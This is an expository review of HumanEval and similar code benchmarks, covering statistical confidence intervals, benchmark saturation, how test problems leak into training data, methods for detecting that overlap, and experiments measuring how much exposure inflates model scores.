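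The Wilson interval, a method from 1927, avoids this. It includes every possible true score that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, using the standard error that would apply if that possible score were the true one. For 161 of 164, or 98.2%, the interval runs from 94.8% to 99.4%. If the true score were 94.8%, the standard error would be 1.74 points, so the measured score would be about 1.96 standard errors away. For a perfect score, the interval starts at 97.7%.

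Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods of calculating intervals on simulated results. They picked true scores at random between 0% and 100%, generated test results from them, and counted how often each interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained the true score too rarely. The Wilson interval performed well, as did a simple Bayesian method that starts by treating all true scores as equally likely and updates on the results.

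Wang, by contrast, considers the normal approximation good enough above about 100 problems. The two views disagree less than they seem to, because Bowyer and colleagues' average includes true scores near 0% and 100%, where the approximation is worst. On HumanEval, the normal and Wilson intervals are almost the same at a score of 50%, but not at 98%. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the normal one for HumanEval.

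The choice is less settled for comparisons between two models. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Arawjo reports that this method gets worse above about 125 problems, which would rule it out for HumanEval. For sets of 15 to 100 problems, Arawjo recommends the mid-p test, a slightly less strict version of the exact sign test. For the 8 to 2 split, the mid-p test gives p = 0.07, while the exact test gives 0.11.

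### Is HumanEval saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, says HumanEval reached that point by 2024 or 2025. It reports that frontier models score 95% or higher and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the dataset.

The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) lists scores for many models. Gemini 3 Pro solved all 164 problems. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one version of Qwen3-235B each scored 98.8%, which is 162 problems, and Kimi K2 Thinking solved 161. The largest gap among these five models is three problems, and even a 3 to 0 split gives p = 0.25. GPT-5.1 solved 159. Its five-problem gap to Gemini 3 Pro is borderline, with p = 0.06 on the exact test and 0.03 on the mid-p version, and it is one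 of many comparisons a reader could pick from the table.

Other benchmarks show that these models are not equally capable. Yang and colleagues also report results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on tasks such as building and debugging software through the command line. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.3% and Kimi K2 Thinking 33.7%, although they are one problem apart on HumanEval.

Developers of smaller and open models still publish HumanEval scores, as Yang and colleagues did for their own models. Developers of frontier models seem to have dropped the benchmark from their headline results. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review from October, lists scores that developers reported for their new models. Its entries for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash include Terminal-Bench but not HumanEval. These companies may still run HumanEval, since a summary table can omit scores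 published elsewhere. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same trend for two other saturated benchmarks, MMLU and the mathematics set MATH-500, but adds that developers may also leave out a score because of cost or strategy.

Small benchmarks may saturate sooner because their noise hides differences that a larger set would reveal. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated. Age and the number of test problems predicted saturation most consistently, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. The effect of size is partly built into their method, which compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the standard error, and the standard error is larger for a small set. They also use the square root of the number of problems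 in that calculation, so HumanEval's 164 problems count as about 13. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories.

### When is a small set enough?

A small benchmark can detect a large difference between models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 solved 145 of the HumanEval problems and ChatGPT solved 120. Even if ChatGPT had solved all 19 problems that GPT-4 failed, GPT-4 would still have solved 44 that ChatGPT failed, and a 44 to 19 split has a p-value below 0.01. The totals alone are therefore enough to conclude that GPT-4 was better. The 164 problems were also more than enough to distinguish Codex from GPT-3 in 2021.

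A small set can also be good for tracking changes to a single model. Two versions of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so pairing their results removes most of the data noise. Wang compares two training methods that started from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. With one answer per task, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors, short of significance. Averaging over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. But with enough answers, even the difference between solving 61% and 60% of the problems can become significant, and a difference that small may not matter to anyone.

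Another argument for small sets is that the same budget can buy better problems. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys checked, at an estimated cost of $2 million. A larger set of easy or carelessly written problems would measure a less useful ability more precisely. Bowyer and colleagues accept small benchmarks and object only to error bars that overstate their precision.

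Very hard problems might also make up for a small sample, because a model cannot produce a working program of several hundred lines by guessing, as it can the answers to some multiple-choice questions. Solving even one important open problem in mathematics would be strong evidence of a model's ability.

Wang accepts that example but doubts that it helps benchmarks much. A single success is so informative only because it is so unlikely, so an evaluator should expect the model to fail and the test to reveal almost nothing. Once models regularly solve some of the problems, a success is no longer surprising. Two models that solve different problems then produce the same kind of noise as two models that guess, and the usual standards apply. Wang's examples include Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks.

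Wang suggests getting more information from each problem instead. An interviewer can learn a lot from one hard question by watching how the candidate solves it, and can often tell whether the candidate has memorised the answer. A code benchmark usually records only whether the program passed, even if the model worked on it for hours.

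## How do benchmark problems get into training data, and how is the overlap measured?

Since OpenAI published HumanEval, people have copied its problems into public code, translated them and sent them to commercial models. Language models have also written similar problems, and programmers had written many of the same short functions before the benchmark existed. A search of training data finds all of these, often with no easy way to tell which matches came from the benchmark.

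### Copies, tutorials and translations

Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for each HumanEval problem and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had copied the whole dataset into their own projects. Developers who collect code from GitHub therefore collect many copies of the benchmark unless they filter them out.

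Some copies look quite different from the original file. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, searched samples of several training collections. In StarCoder-Data, a collection of source code, they found HumanEval's problem on cube numbers reworked as a debugging exercise. The exercise contains the problem description, a solution with one wrong operator, and a question about which line has the error. A filter that looks for the exact reference solution would miss it.

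A problem can also be on the web before it enters a benchmark, as many MBPP problems seem to have been. Dai and colleagues used a tool that searches Bing for each problem's description and flags the problem if a page's wording is more than 0.7 similar on a scale from 0 to 1. It flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test problems. A match means that similar text is online, but doesn't establish whether the page or the benchmark came first.

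Benchmark problems also spread through translation into other programming languages. MXEVAL, one of the benchmarks that Siddiq and colleagues examined, contains 1,934 versions of HumanEval problems in twelve languages. A filter that compares text with the Python originals will miss most of a Java version, but a model can still learn from that version how to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues found that even training on translations into C raised models' scores on the Python problems.

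### Problems written by models

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which a language model generates. They typically collect or generate programming problems, have a model solve them and write tests, and keep the solutions that pass. If the model was trained on HumanEval, the synthetic data may include reworded versions of its problems.

CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems in it, or 12.8% of the benchmark. One HumanEval problem is to sum the numbers from 1 to n, and its reference solution is `return sum(range(n + 1))`. The CodeAlpaca version computes the same sum with a loop.

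A model could easily have produced that exercise without having read HumanEval. Matton and colleagues point out that there are a limited number of short, self-contained problems of the kind interviewers ask, and a synthetic dataset with 100,000 examples may cover most of them. They could not tell whether this or leakage explains the strong resemblance between HumanEval and evol-instruct, a popular synthetic dataset. Adding evol-instruct to the training of one of Cohere's models raised its HumanEval score by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but did not change its score on their own benchmark, LBPP.

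The two explanations have much the same consequence for interpreting the score. A model trained on nearly every simple exercise will do well on HumanEval, but its score is weak evidence of how well it handles other kinds of problems.

### Test queries that return as training data

Anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends the benchmark problems to the company that runs it. The company may later select user queries, have people write good answers to them, and train its next model on these examples. Matton and colleagues warn that benchmark problems can enter training data this way even if a developer has removed them from all its public sources. Testers often reword or reformat the problems, which makes them harder to filter out.

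To look for signs of this, they gave incomplete versions of HumanEval problems to a popular commercial system, which they do not name. The instructions were too vague to determine a single answer, but the system's output matched the reference solution exactly. This is good evidence that the model had memorised the solutions, but not that the solutions came from earlier queries, since the model could have learned them from GitHub.

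### Choosing a model by its benchmark score

A developer can overfit to HumanEval even if none of its text is in the training data. Developers save many versions of a model during training and choose one to release. If they choose the version with the highest HumanEval score, that score will tend to overstate the model's coding ability.

Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each gives one answer per problem. The prediction noise in Miller's example (a variance of 1/6) would alone typically shift each score by about 3.2 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores would be about 5 points above the mean. Testing the winner again would remove this advantage. But some versions may also happen to suit these 164 problems better than they suit programming in general, and repeating the test would not remove that advantage.

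Matton and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. They argue that even if a developer uses HumanEval only to choose between versions of a model, and treats actual use as the real test, the benchmark is useful only if it resembles what people do with the model.

The LBPP results include a possible example of overfitting to HumanEval. Mistral Large scored 92% on HumanEval, the highest of 28 models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88%. On LBPP, Mistral Large scored 50% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%. The 4-point lead on HumanEval could be chance, but the 14-point gap on LBPP's 161 problems probably is not. Either overfitting or a real weakness on harder problems would explain the reversal. Across all the models, scores on the two benchmarks correlated strongly.

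### Matching the text

Developers search training data for benchmark problems either to remove them (decontamination) or to report the overlap. The simplest method is to look for exact copies. A slightly looser one is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI counted a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. The GPT-4 check flagged 25% of HumanEval.

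Another common method, MinHash, reduces each document to a short numerical fingerprint based on the word sequences it contains. Documents that share many sequences tend to have similar fingerprints, so a computer can find likely duplicates without comparing every pair in full. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) applies MinHash to 83 software engineering benchmarks, partly because the method works on both code and ordinary text, such as bug reports, and partly because developers of models such as Qwen and StarCoder already used it to remove duplicates from training data.

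These methods are fast but not well suited to code, because similar text is a poor guide to what programs do, a problem that also affects BLEU scores. Matton and colleagues cite an exact search of OSCAR, a collection of web pages, that found only 2 of HumanEval's 164 problems (1.22%). This may be partly because web pages contain fewer copies than GitHub does.

### Matching the program

One MBPP problem asks whether all the numbers in a list are different. Its reference solution, `test_distinct(data)`, checks whether `len(data) == len(set(data))`. Converting a list to a set removes duplicates, so the two lengths are equal only if there were none. The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code from GitHub, contains a function `is_simple(graph)` that makes the same comparison, `len(graph) == len(set(graph))`, but returns 1.0 or 0.0 instead of True or False.

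An n-gram filter that requires ten or thirteen identical tokens in a row would miss this match. If each name and symbol counts as one token, the longest run the two functions share is `) == len(set(`, which is six tokens. Any longer run would include the variable name, which differs between the two.

Edit distance tolerates small differences better. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Codex's answer to problem 42, `[i + 1 for i in l]`, is four edits from the reference solution, `[(e + 1) for e in l]`. Dividing the count by the length of the texts gives a similarity score, which *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) reports on a scale from 0 to 100. The two functions that check for duplicates score 79, which is not very high, since programs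 that score 70 are usually no longer similar. Longer variable names would lower the score further.

A syntax tree represents a program's structure. For both functions, the tree describes a check of a variable's length against the length of a set made from it. Variable names, spaces and indentation do not affect the comparison of trees. Riddell and colleagues compared the trees with Dolos, a program teachers use to detect plagiarism in programming assignments. Dolos gave the two functions a score of 93, perhaps below 100 because their return values differ.

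Comparing syntax trees can also miss copies. The Stack contains a nearly exact copy of another MBPP solution with most of its lines commented out. The copy's edit-distance score is 91, but its syntax-tree score is 0 because syntax trees leave out comments.

Dolos also produces false matches, because it ignores some differences that change what code does. It gave a perfect score to two functions, one counting the numbers in a list that are at least zero and the other counting those that are at most zero. It also matched `return (n % 10)`, which gives the last digit of a number, with `return (b << 1)`, which doubles a number.

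### A search of the Pile and the Stack

Riddell and colleagues used both measures to search two public training collections, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP. The Pile is a general text collection from 2020 that includes code from GitHub. They chose these collections because developers had trained open models on them, Pythia and CodeGen-NL on the Pile and StarCoderBase on the Stack. They left out models with instruction training because its effect would have been hard to separate from that of the pretraining data.

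Comparing syntax trees throughout such large collections would have been too slow, so the search had two stages. The first stage moved through the code one character at a time, and at each step used edit distance to compare the reference solution with a stretch of code of the same length. It kept the 500 most similar stretches for each problem, and the second stage ran Dolos on these. A program's final score was the higher of its two scores, and a problem counted as "seen" if any program reached 100.

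By this standard, models trained on the Pile had seen 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions, and models trained on the Stack had seen 18.9%. For MBPP, the figures were 3.6% and 20.8%. The Stack's matches remained even though its makers had already filtered it for both benchmarks by matching strings.

The largest models in each family did far better on problems with a perfect match in their own training data. (The counts follow from the published percentages.)

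| Benchmark and collection | Model | Matched problems solved | Other problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval in the Stack | StarCoderBase, 15.5 billion parameters | 20 of 31 (64.5%) | 30 of 133 (22.6%) |
| HumanEval in the Pile | CodeGen-NL, 16 billion parameters | 12 of 20 (60.0%) | 12 of 144 (8.3%) |
| MBPP in the Stack | StarCoderBase, 15.5 billion parameters | 74 of 104 (71.2%) | 134 of 396 (33.8%) |

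Even with only 31 matched problems, StarCoderBase's gap of 42 points on HumanEval is about 4.5 standard errors, far too large to be chance.

Riddell and colleagues also recalculated the scores without the matched problems. On HumanEval, StarCoderBase's score fell from 30.5% to 22.6%, and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia's fell from 9.8% to 4.2%. The order of the models did not change. When the researchers removed every MBPP problem with a match score above 80, StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia shrank from 23.8 points to 13.9. But they removed different problems for each model, depending on its training data, so the two models' new scores are based on different sets of problems.

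### Memory or easy problems?

A model could do better on the HumanEval problems that have a match in the training data because those problems are easier, not because it memorized the solutions. Short, common functions are easier to write, and programmers write them more often, so they are more likely to have a match.

The matches make this plausible. Eight HumanEval problems had ten or more perfect matches in the Pile, and seven of those have a one-line solution. One asks for the sum of two numbers, and `return x + y` must appear in many programs. Some matches are false. The reference solution to the decoding problem applies an encoding function twice, and Dolos matched it with an unrelated line of code that calls one function inside another. Codex solved that problem only 0.5% of the time.

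The dates are even stronger evidence, because the Pile came out in 2020 and HumanEval in 2021, so none of the 20 matches in the Pile can be a copy of the benchmark. Yet CodeGen-NL has a 52-point gap between matched and unmatched problems. A large gap can therefore arise without leakage from HumanEval, although the model may have memorised common functions from other sources. Of the 31 HumanEval problems with a match in the Stack, 16 also have one in the Pile, so programmers were already writing solutions to at least half of them before the benchmark existed.

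Riddell and colleagues checked whether the matched problems were just easier by looking at how models trained on the other collection did on them. StarCoderBase, trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems with a match in the Stack. CodeGen-NL, trained on the Pile, where only 2 of the 104 had a match, solved 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of all MBPP problems. The 104 problems were apparently harder than average for a model that had not seen the solutions, which is good evidence that exposure helped StarCoderBase on MBPP.

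The same check is much weaker for HumanEval. CodeGen-NL's training data also has matches for 16 of the 31 problems, which leaves only 15 with matches in StarCoderBase's training data alone. The HumanEval gap could come from memorization, easier problems or both, and only experiments that control a model's training data can separate the two causes.

A model that has seen a solution does not always solve the problem either. One MBPP problem asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on. The Stack contains the reference solution at least ten times, but StarCoderBase wrote a program that adds up all the numbers below n. Riddell and colleagues suggest that the description is the hard part. They searched only for solutions, and a model that has seen the correct code without the description may not connect the two.

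Their search could also miss real copies. They looked for one solution per problem, though most problems have several, and searched only the GitHub part of the Pile and the Python part of the Stack. A copy with long new variable names might not be among the 500 closest matches by edit distance, in which case Dolos would never examine it.

### Matching the meaning

Researchers use embeddings to find reworded problems. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers choose a threshold and flag every pair of texts whose similarity exceeds it. The search misses rewordings if the threshold is too high and flags problems that merely share a topic if it is too low.

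Yang and colleagues add a second step to avoid depending on the threshold. For each benchmark problem, their "LLM decontaminator" uses embeddings to find the most similar training examples, then prompts a strong language model such as GPT-4 to check whether any of them rewords the problem.

They tested this on pairs of texts. Half the pairs were random, and the rest each contained a HumanEval problem and a disguised version of it. To disguise a problem, they told a language model to rename every variable, reword the comments, invent new examples, replace one kind of loop with another and, if possible, use a different algorithm. The model could also insert useless commands.

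The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged pairs that match) and recall (the share of matching pairs that the method flags). With precision P and recall R, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a method scores well only if both are high. Random guessing scores 0.5 in this test.

| Method | Exact copy | Reworded in Python | Translated into C | Translated into JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
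| Shared run of 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings (CodeLlama) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Embeddings (Multi-QA BERT) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings and language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The n-gram matching scores are zero by design, because Yang and colleagues kept rewriting each problem until an overlap check no longer detected it. The zeros show that rewritten problems can evade such a filter completely, but not how often real training data contains them. Training on the rewritten Python problems still raised the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama's score on HumanEval from 36.0% to 81.1%.

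Yang and colleagues then searched samples of real pretraining collections and found matches for 31 HumanEval problems in 4 gigabytes of the Stack, 26 in StarCoder-Data and 14 in RedPajama. They also found matches in synthetic datasets, including 13 in Evol-Instruct-Code. The match they print from the Stack, for a problem about strings without repeated neighbouring letters, copies the description and solution directly rather than rewording them. The match from Evol-Instruct-Code is a standard Fibonacci function, which may not come from HumanEval.

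Riddell and colleagues also found 31 matches in the Stack, but the identical count is probably a coincidence. They searched 60 gigabytes for similar solutions, while Yang and colleagues searched 4 gigabytes for similar problems, and the two lists of matches may differ.

Siddiq and colleagues, unlike the other two groups, reported no contamination in the same collection. They used a lookup tool from the makers of the Stack to check whether it contained OpenAI's original HumanEval dataset. The results probably differ because the other two groups looked for anything similar, while a search for OpenAI's own files would miss a copy in someone else's project.

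### Grades of overlap

These disagreements are partly about what should count as a match. Researchers who study copied code have long distinguished several degrees of similarity. Siddiq and colleagues, for example, separate code that differs only in layout and comments from code with new names, and both from code with added or changed statements. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, apply a similar idea to whole problems, with three grades of overlap:

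- **Functionally identical:** a solution to one problem also solves the other without changes. For example, one asks for the maximum of a list and the other for the largest number in an array.
- **Nearly identical:** the problems differ in a detail. The second might ask for the maximum and its position.
- **Shared logic:** the goals differ, but the same method solves both.

Their system, TRACER, compares a benchmark with a post-training dataset in four steps. First, a language model rewrites all the problem descriptions in a uniform style. An embedding model then scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. Pairs at 0.9 or above count as identical and those at 0.6 or below as unrelated. A language model reads the remaining pairs and grades them. Finally, a language model removes problems that a single built-in function can solve, such as the earlier example of finding the maximum of a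 list, because these are common in textbooks.

To test TRACER, Di and colleagues paired problems from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench with problems from CodeAlpaca and two other synthetic datasets. Two of them graded each pair by hand. The final test set had 540 pairs, of which 29 were functionally identical, 108 nearly identical, 128 related by shared logic and 275 unrelated. They sampled only pairs that an embedding model had already scored as similar, so although almost half the pairs overlap to some degree, that share is not a contamination rate.

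With GPT-5 as the language model, TRACER had an average F1 of 0.91 across the four categories. It did best on functionally identical pairs (0.96) and unrelated ones (0.95), and worst on those with shared logic (0.84). With Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, the average was 0.72. GPT-5's mistakes usually came from giving too much weight to the wording and missing the method the two problems had in common.

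The steps before and after the grading also affected accuracy. F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.72 without the uniform rewriting, and to 0.74 without the removal of trivial problems. It fell to 0.37 when Di and colleagues replaced the language model's judgement with embedding thresholds alone.

TRACER outperformed earlier methods on the simpler question of whether a pair overlaps at all. Its F1 was 0.92, compared with 0.65 for the method of Riddell and colleagues and 0.29 for that of Yang and colleagues, which had done very well in its own test. Yang and colleagues' method produced no false positives, but it found only 17% of the overlapping pairs.

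Much of that difference comes from how contamination is defined. Di and colleagues counted all three grades as contamination, for a total of 265 pairs, but 128 of those shared only a method. A tool that looks for rewordings of the same problem should reject those 128, so its recall would be only 52% even if it found every identical and nearly identical pair. The tool found about 45 pairs, so it also missed many close variants.

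Whether shared logic should count as contamination is debatable. A model that learns to find the longest string in a list, and later solves the same problem with an added rule for ties, has arguably just learned to program. Because matches are graded rather than marked yes or no, readers can count only the closer ones.

Cost limits the use of such a system. Sending every candidate pair in the experiment to GPT-5 would have cost about $1,636, and the embedding step reduced this to $129. But CodeAlpaca has only 20,000 examples, while the 4-gigabyte sample of the Stack that Yang and colleagues searched has 500,000. All of these searches also require access to the training data. If a model's developer keeps that data private, outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour.

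## How much does exposure to the problems raise a model's score?

The measured gain ranges from nothing to more than 60 percentage points. It depends on how often the model saw the problems, how much other training followed, whether the wording was the same, and how long the answers are.

Researchers have measured the gain in two ways. Some add benchmark problems to a model's training data and see how far the score rises. This isolates the effect of exposure, but the amount of exposure is artificial. Others write a new set of problems that resembles the old one and check whether released models do worse on it. A lower score may mean that the old problems contaminated the training data or that the new ones are harder.

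### Training directly on the test problems

The largest gains come from training a model on a benchmark and little else. Yang and colleagues trained two sizes of CodeLlama, an open model for code, on HumanEval in this way.

| Added training data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% |
| HumanEval reworded in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
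| HumanEval translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| HumanEval translated into five languages, including C | 59.8% | 67.1% |

The reworded Python problems raised the larger model's score by 45 points and the smaller model's by 35. The C versions alone raised both scores by 12 to 13 points.

These figures are close to an upper limit. In a real training run, the same problems would be scattered among billions or trillions of other tokens, and the model would then continue training on other text.

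### How many copies does it take?

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues came closer to real conditions by training models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data for comparison and inserted each of the others between 4 and 144 times, at random positions.

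| Model size (parameters) | Questions not in training | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and about 16 for the two largest. Each model in this experiment trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models also had more training data. When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, size mattered more, and four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Bordt and colleagues did not include a single-copy condition because in early trials one copy often changed accuracy by only one or two points, within their margin of error.

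The pattern is very different when models have to write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text and up to 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost nothing, just like models that had never seen the problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

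The format of the answers probably explains much of the difference. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. To reproduce a memorised solution, it has to get every token right. If it gets each token right with probability 0.99, it will reproduce a 20-token answer 82% of the time but a 200-token answer only 13%. Schaeffer and colleagues did find that scores fell as solutions got longer.

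HumanEval also requires written answers, but many are short. The reference solution to problem 42 is a single line, so a model could probably memorise it from fewer copies than it would need for a typical MATH solution. Schaeffer and colleagues leave experiments on code for future work.

They also found that randomness hurts memorised answers most. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Memorised solutions therefore help most when the model always chooses the most probable token, as it does in some HumanEval evaluations.

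The number of copies may not be the best measure of exposure. One hundred copies of the MATH test set come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training data. Matton and colleagues found a similar number of GitHub hits per HumanEval problem, a median of 99, but if a problem takes 200 tokens, 99 copies of HumanEval come to only about 3 million tokens. Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, so HumanEval's share would be roughly 100,000 times smaller than MATH's share in the experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that memorisation may depend on this share, but did not settle the question.

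Exposure too light to change a model's score can still have a detectable effect. After training on even one copy of the test set, the models assigned noticeably higher probability to the reference solutions, although they still could not write those solutions out.

### How later training dilutes exposure

Bordt and colleagues also tested how long the effect lasts. They inserted the questions only during an early part of a 124-million-parameter model's training, then continued with clean text. They measured training in units of 20 tokens per parameter, or about 2.5 billion tokens for this model. Every level of contamination still raised accuracy after one more unit, but after five, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave it no advantage.

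*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found substantial forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five units. The paper suggests that the groups of questions differed in difficulty to begin with.

Larger models forget too. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four copies of each question from four benchmarks. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then continued its normal training for 13% of the remaining steps, which erased 87% of the gain and left about 2 points.

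Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters by a tiny fraction at every training step. If the learning rate at step i is γ_i and the weight decay setting is λ, the contribution of an update made at step s has shrunk by step t to

w = (1 − γ_{s+1} λ) × (1 − γ_{s+2} λ) × … × (1 − γ_t λ)

of its original size. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the contribution, and after 100,000 steps about 5% is left. In their experiments, Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot even faster than this. They used the formula to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

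These results are less reassuring for HumanEval than they may seem. Copies of HumanEval are spread across many repositories, so they are likely to appear throughout a model's training. Bordt and colleagues found that exposure had the strongest effect when questions were spread evenly over the run, even compared with concentrating them near the end. Forgetting also depends on a steady supply of new text. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead, the advantage from exposure levelled off above zero.

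The other reason is that contamination can happen in post-training, when little training remains. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a real case in Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series. The data for its final training stage contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, though the stage also included other training. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

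### Does the wording have to match?

Spiesberger and colleagues mainly studied what they call soft contamination, which is training on problems that share a test problem's content but not its text. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. By this standard, every MBPP problem they checked had at least one duplicate. Together, the standard filters they tried caught only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

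This definition is broad enough to cover more general problems as well as rewordings, and MBPP consists of common exercises such as flattening a nested list. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, which would be about 800 per problem in Olmo 3's main set of 2 million instruction examples. Most of these duplicates were probably never derived from MBPP.

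To measure how much exposure raises a model's score, researchers split MBPP in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. They used HumanEval as a control.

| Added training data | MBPP, half with duplicates | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

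Training on exact copies helped almost only on the problems the model had seen. Training on semantic duplicates helped about equally on both halves, and helped even more on HumanEval. The model seems to have become better at short Python exercises, which is what these benchmarks are meant to measure. The worked answers in the training data came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo 3 may also have learned from Claude's reasoning.

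However, the samples are small, so each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. In an unpaired comparison, the 7-point rise on the other half of MBPP is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the 12-point rise on HumanEval is about 2.2.

A second experiment used an amount of duplication modelled on that found for MBPP. It tested MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that had no duplicates in the Olmo 3 data searched. The 10,000 training examples included four semantic duplicates of each mystery in one half of MuSR. After ten passes through this data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *other* half than versions trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean version got worse during training.

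Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains "shallow generalization" when they extend to unseen problems from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. For MuSR, the evidence that the gains did not extend to a related benchmark is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related benchmark, where guessing would give about 24%, so that benchmark may have been too hard for any improvement to show.

By contrast, when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed the numbers, the scores of even their most contaminated models fell back to almost zero. Their models were probably too small to do more than repeat the solutions. The largest had 344 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the smaller CodeLlama, which doubled its HumanEval score after training on reworded problems. CodeLlama could already program, so it could recognise the same task in new words.

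### Measuring memory without skill

In most of these experiments, a higher score could come from remembering the answers or from learning how to solve such problems. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) ruled out the second explanation by using programming tasks written so that their answers cannot be worked out.

One task might be to select all records whose value is at least some threshold, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the options. A fixed program inserts the model's choice into working code and runs it. Only one option is correct, and it is tied to an arbitrary key, so a model can know it only from training. A model without that information has to guess and gets 25% on average.

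Singh made 2,048 such tasks, half in Python and half in SQL. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. One was trained on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Each task therefore has a result with exposure and one without, so easier tasks cannot explain a higher score with exposure. Each answer appeared 64 times in the training data, 32 times in each of two formats.

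| Model | Language | Without exposure | With exposure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points |

All four gains are statistically clear. The larger model gained more in SQL but less in Python, so the gains show no simple effect of model size.

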